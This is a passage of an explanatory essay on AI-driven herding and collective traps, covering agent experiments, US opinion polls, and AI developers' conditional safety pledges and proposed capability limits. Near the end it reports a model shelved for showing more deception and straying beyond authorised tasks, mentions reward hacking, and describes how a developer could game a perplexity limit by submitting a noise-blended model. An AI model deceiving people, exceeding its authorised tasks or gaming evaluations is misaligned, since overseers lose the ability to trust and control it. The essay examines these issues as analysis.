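In this model, the group therefore always ends up with the AI's answer and is wrong 10% of the time, no matter how many analysts use the AI. This error rate is much lower than the 25% in the basic model with coin tosses, but slightly higher than the 8% for a vote among eleven independent signals.

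The AI dominates in this way only if it is more reliable than two independent signals that agree, which here means being right more than 84.5% of the time. Between 70% and 84.5%, improving the AI's accuracy can make the group more likely to go wrong, because a cascade can start after fewer supporting recommendations, when the group has collected less independent evidence. In Wang's example, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps by 3 or 4 percentage points at certain levels of accuracy, and the AI then has to improve by another 4 or 5 points to offset the jump. Tests of the AI alone would show steady improvement and miss these jumps.

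In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which everyone sees the AI's verdict, such as a label marking a news story on social media as probably false. If the AI is at least as accurate as a typical reader, a reader who reasons correctly will follow the label whatever she thinks of the story. Everyone after her will do the same, so the comments will add no information beyond the label.

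Suppose the AI's label is right 70% of the time and each reader alone is right 65% of the time. Ten thousand readers who follow the label will agree with one another and be wrong 30% of the time. If 101 of them judged the story without seeing the label or each other's comments, their majority vote would be wrong about 0.1% of the time.

Real readers behave somewhat differently. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment in which an AI judged news stories better than the participants did. On average, participants gave the AI less weight than their own impressions, but as much as the judgments of three to six other people. Most therefore kept contributing their own judgments, while a minority deferred to the AI at once. As in the older laboratory games, people's reluctance to defer reduced their accuracy somewhat but kept the crowd's judgments informative. In simulations,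 relying too heavily on a weak AI did more damage than ignoring a strong one. Showing different users the verdicts of different AIs helped more reliably than calling in experts when opinion was slow to settle.

All of these models take people's independent knowledge as given, but using AI may erode it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that someone who works through a problem learns about her own situation and also adds a little to what everyone knows. A doctor who puzzles over an odd case, for example, may tell her colleagues about it. If AI spares people the effort, that contribution disappears too. If people had little independent knowledge left, a cascade would become lock-in, because evidence that the AI was wrong would no longer send them back to their own judgment.

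Evidence from real markets is less gloomy, at least in places where people value analysis. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares two websites where investors exchange views. On Seeking Alpha, which publishes articles about shares, the tone of AI-assisted articles helped predict returns, and users disagreed less. Because the articles seem to have contained real information, the fall in disagreement was not necessarily a sign of herding. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, AI use followed surges of buying by small investors, and the researchers found signs that AI use distorted beliefs. Since people chose when to use AI, the comparison cannot show how much of either result AI caused.

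### Models that follow popularity

AI agents increasingly respond to one another's choices, so it matters whether they copy them. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, published in October 2026, reran the music-download experiment with AI models in place of teenagers. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one population of agents chose independently, while agents in 16 other populations could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. In eight of the 16, the most popular songs also came first in the list.

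When the titles were in random order, all 13 models produced less predictable hits than people had in the original experiment. When popular songs came first, three of the models produced slightly more predictable hits than people had. Models that don't reason step by step before answering were nearly twice as unpredictable as those that do.

The human crowds had also tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human populations, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. The models did not improve consistently, and when popular songs came first, the models' average change was close to zero. A song that became popular early by chance was therefore more likely to stay popular among the models.

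The comparison with people is rough because people heard the songs, while the models only read the words. Each population also consisted of copies of one model, and the task had no right answer. Since the more capable models were less easily swayed, the problem may shrink as models improve, at least on simple tasks.

### Models that ignore the crowd

A trading experiment points the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) gave four AI models a task that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had used in a 2009 study of 32 finance professionals in London, and averaged the results. Traders buy or sell an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the current price, the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

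In the first of two versions, the price takes full account of earlier trades, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In the second, the dealer who sets the price is unsure whether anyone has any information, so the price moves too slowly. A trader who sees a run of purchases can then profit by buying even if her own signal is bad.

| | Professionals who followed their own signal | Models that followed their own signal | Decisions in which herding would have paid |
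|---|---|---|---|
| Price keeps up with trades | 46% | 61% | None |
| Price lags behind trades | 51% | 97% | 37% for models, 40% for professionals |

The models did not follow the herd once in either version. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI-guided trading could therefore lead to fewer bubbles.

The models' explanations are less encouraging, because they show that the models mostly overlooked the other traders' decisions. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. But the earlier trades were evidence too, and they raised those values to 96 and 83, so Claude should have bought either way. The professionals also missed most of these opportunities.

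The models herded in 47% of their decisions when Hansen and Lee told them when herding would be profitable, and their average expected profit roughly quadrupled. A bank would presumably set up its trading agents to make money, so the uninstructed models may be a poor guide to the agents banks will use. In February 2025 Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025).

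The models also responded to the colours of the signals, not just the information in them. When green stood for good news and red for bad, they followed their signals 99% of the time. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the share fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models did the opposite of what both signals implied.

### How both results can be true

The two experiments gave the models very different reasons to copy. A trader could calculate an answer from a signal of known reliability, while an agent choosing among 48 unfamiliar titles had almost no information except the number beside each one. Copying also becomes more expensive in a market because purchases push up the price, whereas a popular song is as easy to recommend as an obscure one.

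The models Hansen and Lee used, from 2024 and early 2025, also varied widely around the averages. In the first version of the game, Llama 3 followed its private signal 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 only 37%. In both experiments, models responded to whatever information the task made easy to use, which was the popularity count in one and the private signal in the other. A general claim about whether AI models herd is therefore of little use without a description of the task.

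Using more capable models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Position: Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that when models judged a case in turn, small ones agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while large ones agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The paper attributes this to cascades, in which later models copy earlier judgments. But later models with the same blind spot as the first would repeat its error without copying it, so agreement alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

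Simulated markets also give mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models kept prices close to the asset's real value in a game where human traders usually create bubbles, but the models' results varied less than people's. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) also found less variety in models' strategies. However, *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 models and found that they behaved very differently from one another, and that markets with a mix of models could swing widely without any outside shock. Using several models may prevent a single shared error, but it does not guarantee a stable market.

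### The empty road

Models can also crowd together without copying each other or sharing a mistaken fact. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a GPT model choose daily between two identical roads. A trip took close to 20 minutes on an almost empty road, 60 minutes if the copies split evenly, and 100 minutes if they all took the same road.

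When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the agents split fairly evenly and averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably switch to that road and might congest it. About 96% of the agents took the other road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. Hardly any did, and the pattern was still there after 100 rounds.

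Most of the agents' stated reasons for staying put mentioned that other drivers would switch. But the other drivers were running the same model and stayed put for the same reason. This does not fit any of the four mechanisms behind a rush. No agent was imitating another, and this was not a collective trap, where an agent that left the crowd by itself would have been worse off. The problem came from giving the same message to agents that all reacted to it the same way.

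Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split between the roads and averaged 62 minutes per trip. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, which probably helped keep the roads balanced. Giving agents different information also reduced travel times. In groups of 20, trips averaged 65 minutes when only five agents received the warning and the rest received plain travel times, compared with 71 when none received the warning and 95 when all did.

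The problem's severity varied by model. The warning pushed Claude Haiku and Gemini in the same direction but added only about 3 minutes to Claude Haiku's trips and 5 to Gemini's. Letting the original model reason before it answered reduced the crowding. But a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its normal reasoning setting even without the warning, so reasoning models were not as steady with roads as they had been with songs. All of the agents were told to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another.

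In mixed groups, people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. In a group of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. If the agents had been travelling on behalf of owners, their shared reasoning would have added 36 minutes a day to the owners' travel time.

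## Public worry, continued use and the developers' race, 2025 and 2026

In the mixed groups, people who wanted to avoid the traffic took the other road, but people who are worried about AI cannot avoid it as easily, and many of them use it. More than a billion people now use AI, and in the United States its use has been growing while public opinion of it has been getting worse.

People who use AI while telling pollsters that it may threaten humanity fit the image of the herd badly. In an information cascade, people join because the crowd seems to know something, so they should believe they are making a good choice. These users either have another reason to use AI or mean less by their answers than the headlines suggest.

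### What the polls asked

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast, roughly a quarter thought it was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. In February, 63% of Americans had said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% had said "too slowly", according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

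Other pollsters asked about the danger itself. Quinnipiac University asked in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll in which 3,008 registered voters were asked instead whether extinction was likely. Roser (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys, in which some questions were about feelings and others about harm and benefit.

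| What the pollster asked Americans | Answers | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly | September | Labow |
| Are you concerned that it could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat | September | Quinnipiac |
| Is it likely to make humanity extinct? | 27% yes | May and June | Jain |
| Will it do more harm or good in your daily life? | 53% harm, 34% good | September | Quinnipiac |
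| Are you more concerned or excited, or equally both? | 52% concerned, 9% excited | June | Roser |

Many more people were concerned about human survival (73%) than thought extinction likely (27%), mainly because the questions were worded differently. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred can truthfully say that it "could potentially" happen and that she is somewhat concerned, as she might be about a house fire, without calling it likely.

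Survey results also depend on whether people are offered a middle option. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Quinnipiac offered no such option in its question about daily life, and about a third of people gave the favourable answer. Pew's 9% therefore understates enthusiasm for AI. But negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys that Roser compared, each of which used a random sample instead of volunteers.

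Few voters seem to treat the worry as a political priority. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. About nine in ten of those who expected extinction put two other issues first. Jain's title describes this as not caring, which goes too far. A voter who can name only two issues may choose rent and medical bills because she thinks politicians could do something about them.

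### Whether the worried people are the users

Between April and November 2025, daily personal use of AI among American adults rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%.

These figures and the polls about worry come from different people, so they can't show directly how many people both use AI and worry about it, but they do set a minimum. If 62% of adults still use AI at least occasionally and 73% are concerned about human survival, the two groups add up to 135% of the population, so at least 35% must belong to both. There is no such minimum for daily users. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) put the share who use chatbots every day at roughly one in four, and 25% and 73% add up to less than 100%, so in principle every daily user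 could be unconcerned.

That is very unlikely, but frequent users do worry less. A Gallup and Microsoft survey in 37 countries found that people who used AI more often tended to trust it more and feel better about it, according to Gault (2026), *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. Gallup scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that nobody knows whether using AI calms people down or calm people are readier to use it.

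The United States, Egypt and Palestine were the only three of those countries where negative feelings outweighed positive ones. Canada, the Netherlands, Britain and several other rich countries also ranked near the top for worry, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West". Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, similarly found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited on average, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In Britain 62% were nervous and 29% excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, while nervousness averaged 50% across the 32 countries.

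Ipsos also found that excitement and nervousness often occur in the same person. The two are compatible, since someone can think AI is useful today and dangerous later. Opinion may be shifting towards nervousness, though. In 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos (2026) surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to think that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks.

A person who fears AI can also use it without contradicting herself if refusing would not make her safer. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. If she stops using a chatbot, scammers can still use theirs. Her own use also adds almost nothing to the larger dangers, just as each of the thousand firms in the earlier example added almost nothing to their shared risk.

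She may also use AI because everyone around her does, and would be glad if everyone stopped. That would be a collective trap, in which other people's use makes refusing unpleasant. A poll about worry cannot detect this trap, because it depends on how people compare being the only one without the product with living where nobody has it, and they have experienced neither. Economists have found a way to measure, in money, how people value each situation.

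### The price of leaving alone

In 2023 four economists ran an experiment on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked users to put a value on switching off their accounts for four weeks in three situations:

- they alone would leave, and other students would carry on as before;
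- the researchers had also offered the other participating students at their university money to leave;
- all the participating students at their university would leave, themselves included.

The students' choices involved real money. To put a price on leaving by herself, a student named the smallest payment she would accept, and the researchers might later draw an offer at random. If the offer was at least as large as her price, she got the money and left. If she asked for too much, she could miss an offer she would have gladly taken, and if she asked for too little, she could end up with less than the account was worth to her, so her best choice was to name her true price.

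| Average for current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted when others had also had an offer | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

Economists usually measure a product's value by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up while others keep using it. Both platforms look valuable by that measure, but the average user would have paid to be rid of them if everyone else gave them up too.

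The two prices together show why people stay. Compared with a campus where no one uses TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off when everyone does, including her. If she then left alone, she would need $55 to make up for it, which would put her $79 worse off in total, so she stays. For Instagram, the losses are $6 if she stays and $53 if she leaves alone.

Nobody in this calculation has to be careless, addicted or mistaken about the product. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that such a trap can catch people who foresee everything correctly. In a later policy paper, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they would rather not have. It was the main motive for 76% of the Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users.

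In their account, early users of a platform usually like it, because they would miss little by staying off it. As it grows, staying off becomes more unpleasant, and more of the newcomers wish it did not exist. A product can therefore keep spreading quickly after everyone who wants it already has it.

The share of students who were trapped is less clear than the averages suggest. Among TikTok users, 60% would have paid something for everyone to leave, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok when the researchers asked them directly. Among Instagram users, 46% would have paid, while 57% said they would prefer a world without it.

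The sample also leaned towards people who could imagine leaving. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the study of deactivating accounts. Heavy users who love the platforms may have dropped out. But the students knew that the joint departure would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of their university, and in the Instagram survey they put the chance of this at about 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platforms' existence.

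The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to check that the students did not simply dislike technology companies. The students valued the apps even when the alternative was that nobody would have them, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

### What the same experiment would measure for AI

These results don't necessarily apply to AI. People mostly use chatbots in private, so fear of missing out on friends' lives should matter less, but students and workers may fear falling behind.

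A comparable experiment could ask students how much money they would need to give up chatbots for a term while their classmates kept them, and then how much they would need, or pay, for the whole class to give them up. Suppose they wanted an average of $60 to give them up alone. If they still wanted $50 when the whole class gave them up, chatbots would be like maps, useful whether or not other people use them. If they would instead pay $10 for the whole class to stop, chatbots would be a trap like TikTok, which people use but would prefer that nobody did. The second result could well occur on a course that grades students against each other, since help that improves everyone's essays equally wouldn't change their ranks. The researchers would also have to check that students had stopped using chatbots, which is harder than checking that someone has deactivated an Instagram account.

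Even a perfect version would not measure concern about the danger that Quinnipiac asked about. Removing chatbots from a campus would not slow down any AI developer, so the price would reflect competition between students, not concern about human survival. Researchers could ask people what they would pay for every developer in the world to slow down for a year, but they could not carry out the offer, and people could name any sum, knowing they would never have to pay it.

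The polls also fit more than one explanation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% opposed it. People in a collective trap should want a rule like this because it covers everyone. But people who dislike technology companies would support it too, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

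Companies can profit from this kind of trap. Bursztyn and colleagues note that a producer gains by making life worse for people who don't use its product, for example by making them stand out. IBM's warning to executives who were not using AI could make refusing feel riskier without improving the product.

### Promises to pause, with an exception for rivals

AI developers say they are in much the same position as the students, unwilling to be the only ones to leave. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that by October 2026 even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Several companies had earlier promised to stop unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

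Developers made their first safety promises with little mention of rivals. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below limits they would set themselves.

Developers soon added exceptions. In October 2024 Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same level of danger without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The managers of the thousand firms reasoned the same way, and the result is the same if every developer does so. In April 2025 OpenAI said it too might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first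 that any change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, to announce the change, and to remain more protective than the rival.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause AI development even if competitors did not. Time magazine reported that the new policy committed the company to delay development only if its leaders thought it was ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

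The condition that a developer will pause only if it is ahead fits the model in *Racing to the precipice*, where a larger lead leaves more room for caution. But in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind, no company can be sure it is leading. If three developers are level and each sets this condition, none of them will pause.

The new promise, to stop if rivals do, is at least easier to believe, because a competitive company could keep it. A company that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do may break that promise when stopping becomes expensive, so other developers would be unwise to rely on it. But the new promise is useful only if each developer can find out whether the others have stopped, and these policies provided no way to do that. A company that wrongly believes its rivals are skimping on safety can therefore invoke the exception, and its rivals can then point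 to that company and invoke theirs.

### The model that OpenAI held back

During the developers' race, OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, which check whether a model does what people intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

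When it made this decision, OpenAI evidently thought it could wait without losing the whole race. In November it said its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases in general.

OpenAI gave up fairly little, though. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new model. Delaying a release is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping research. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers would have noticed these faults, whereas they wouldn't notice a small chance of a distant catastrophe.

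### Limits based on predicting text

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

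A shared limit suits a race, but it needs a measure that everyone can check. They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The suggestion came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that a model is choosing between at each step. Suppose a model reads a sentence and gives the next three words, as they actually turn out, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity over those words is

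(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4.

A better model would have given the right words higher probabilities and scored closer to 1. The measure takes little computation, and anyone with the model and the same text should get the same score.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

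A developer might game the test by blending a model's predictions with random guesses. Suppose the model gives the right next word a probability of 0.8, which means a perplexity of 1.25. An equal blend with random guesses among 100,000 words would lower that probability to about 0.4 and double the perplexity to 2.5, but the model's most likely word would still rank first every time. The developer could submit the blended version for the test and use the original for everything else, unless inspectors could tell which one they had.

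The objection about reinforcement learning is more serious, because it does not depend on cheating. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for getting results, such as a program that runs, instead of training it to predict what people have written. This can make the model much better at carrying out tasks but no better at predicting text. If perplexity were the only limit, developers who obeyed it would still want to win, so they would put their effort into training that perplexity does not measure. That training might also be riskier, since a model that learns from rewards may find unintended ways to earn them, like Norbert Wiener's war machine that won on points.

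Kaplan works for one of OpenAI's main rivals, and each company may prefer a measure that suits its own methods. Even so, his objections are to the measure itself. Two competitors publishing comparable figures for their models is a step towards the checking that any agreement would need.

### A bill and a compact

A law can bind every developer in a country, not just the companies that sign an agreement. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that it would criminalise AI that already exists. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement,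 in which AI builds better AI.

Most Americans do not want a general pause in AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll report from September, found that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll that month, 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred a slowdown.

A national law would also leave foreign developers free to carry on, and President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage. Many voters seem less worried about this. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten chose careful development over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Politicians can learn from the poll what voters value, but voters are no better able than anyone else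 to predict what China would do.

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI.

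The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact there could in theory bind the two countries that matter most to the race. Much depends on the independent checks, because almost any government can endorse human control of AI without committing to very much, and a country that signed and then ignored the compact would lose nothing if nobody could detect it. Burnham's order of events also has a drawback, since if every country waits for an international agreement before passing a law, none will have anything to show the others when they meet.

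### Does calling it inevitable make it so?

Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, has argued that calling AI inevitable helps make it so. This is the reverse of Brown and Duguid's point that some warnings are self-unfulfilling. People who could stop AI might not try if they believe a forecast that nobody can.

Whether it does depends on what a developer would gain by racing while others pause. Suppose there are two developers. If both pause, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

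1. A developer who thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will pause can expect 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, from pausing. Racing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, or 1.6, so it pauses.
2. After a year of hearing that nobody can stop AI, it lowers that chance to 40%. Pausing is now worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so it races.
3. If the other developer has heard the same thing, it races too, and each ends up with 1 instead of 3.

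Only the developers' expectations of each other have changed between the first step and the last, not the technology, and the prediction has come true because they believed it. In this case Dignum is right, and a credible public commitment by one developer could undo the damage.

Suppose that racing while the other pauses is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because a developer racing alone could dominate the market permanently. Racing is then better even for a developer that is certain the other will pause. Neither talk of inevitability nor more hopeful talk would change the outcome, because both developers would race regardless, and stopping them would require a limit that binds both.

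The usual reply to Dignum's argument is that a party that stops alone only hands the lead to others. This is true in both versions of the example, since a developer that pauses while its rival races gets nothing. It is weaker outside the example, where a developer far enough ahead can slow down for a while and keep its lead. The reply also applies only to stopping alone, so Trump's worry about China is a reason against an American pause that China could ignore, but a much weaker one against a pause that inspectors could verify in both countries.
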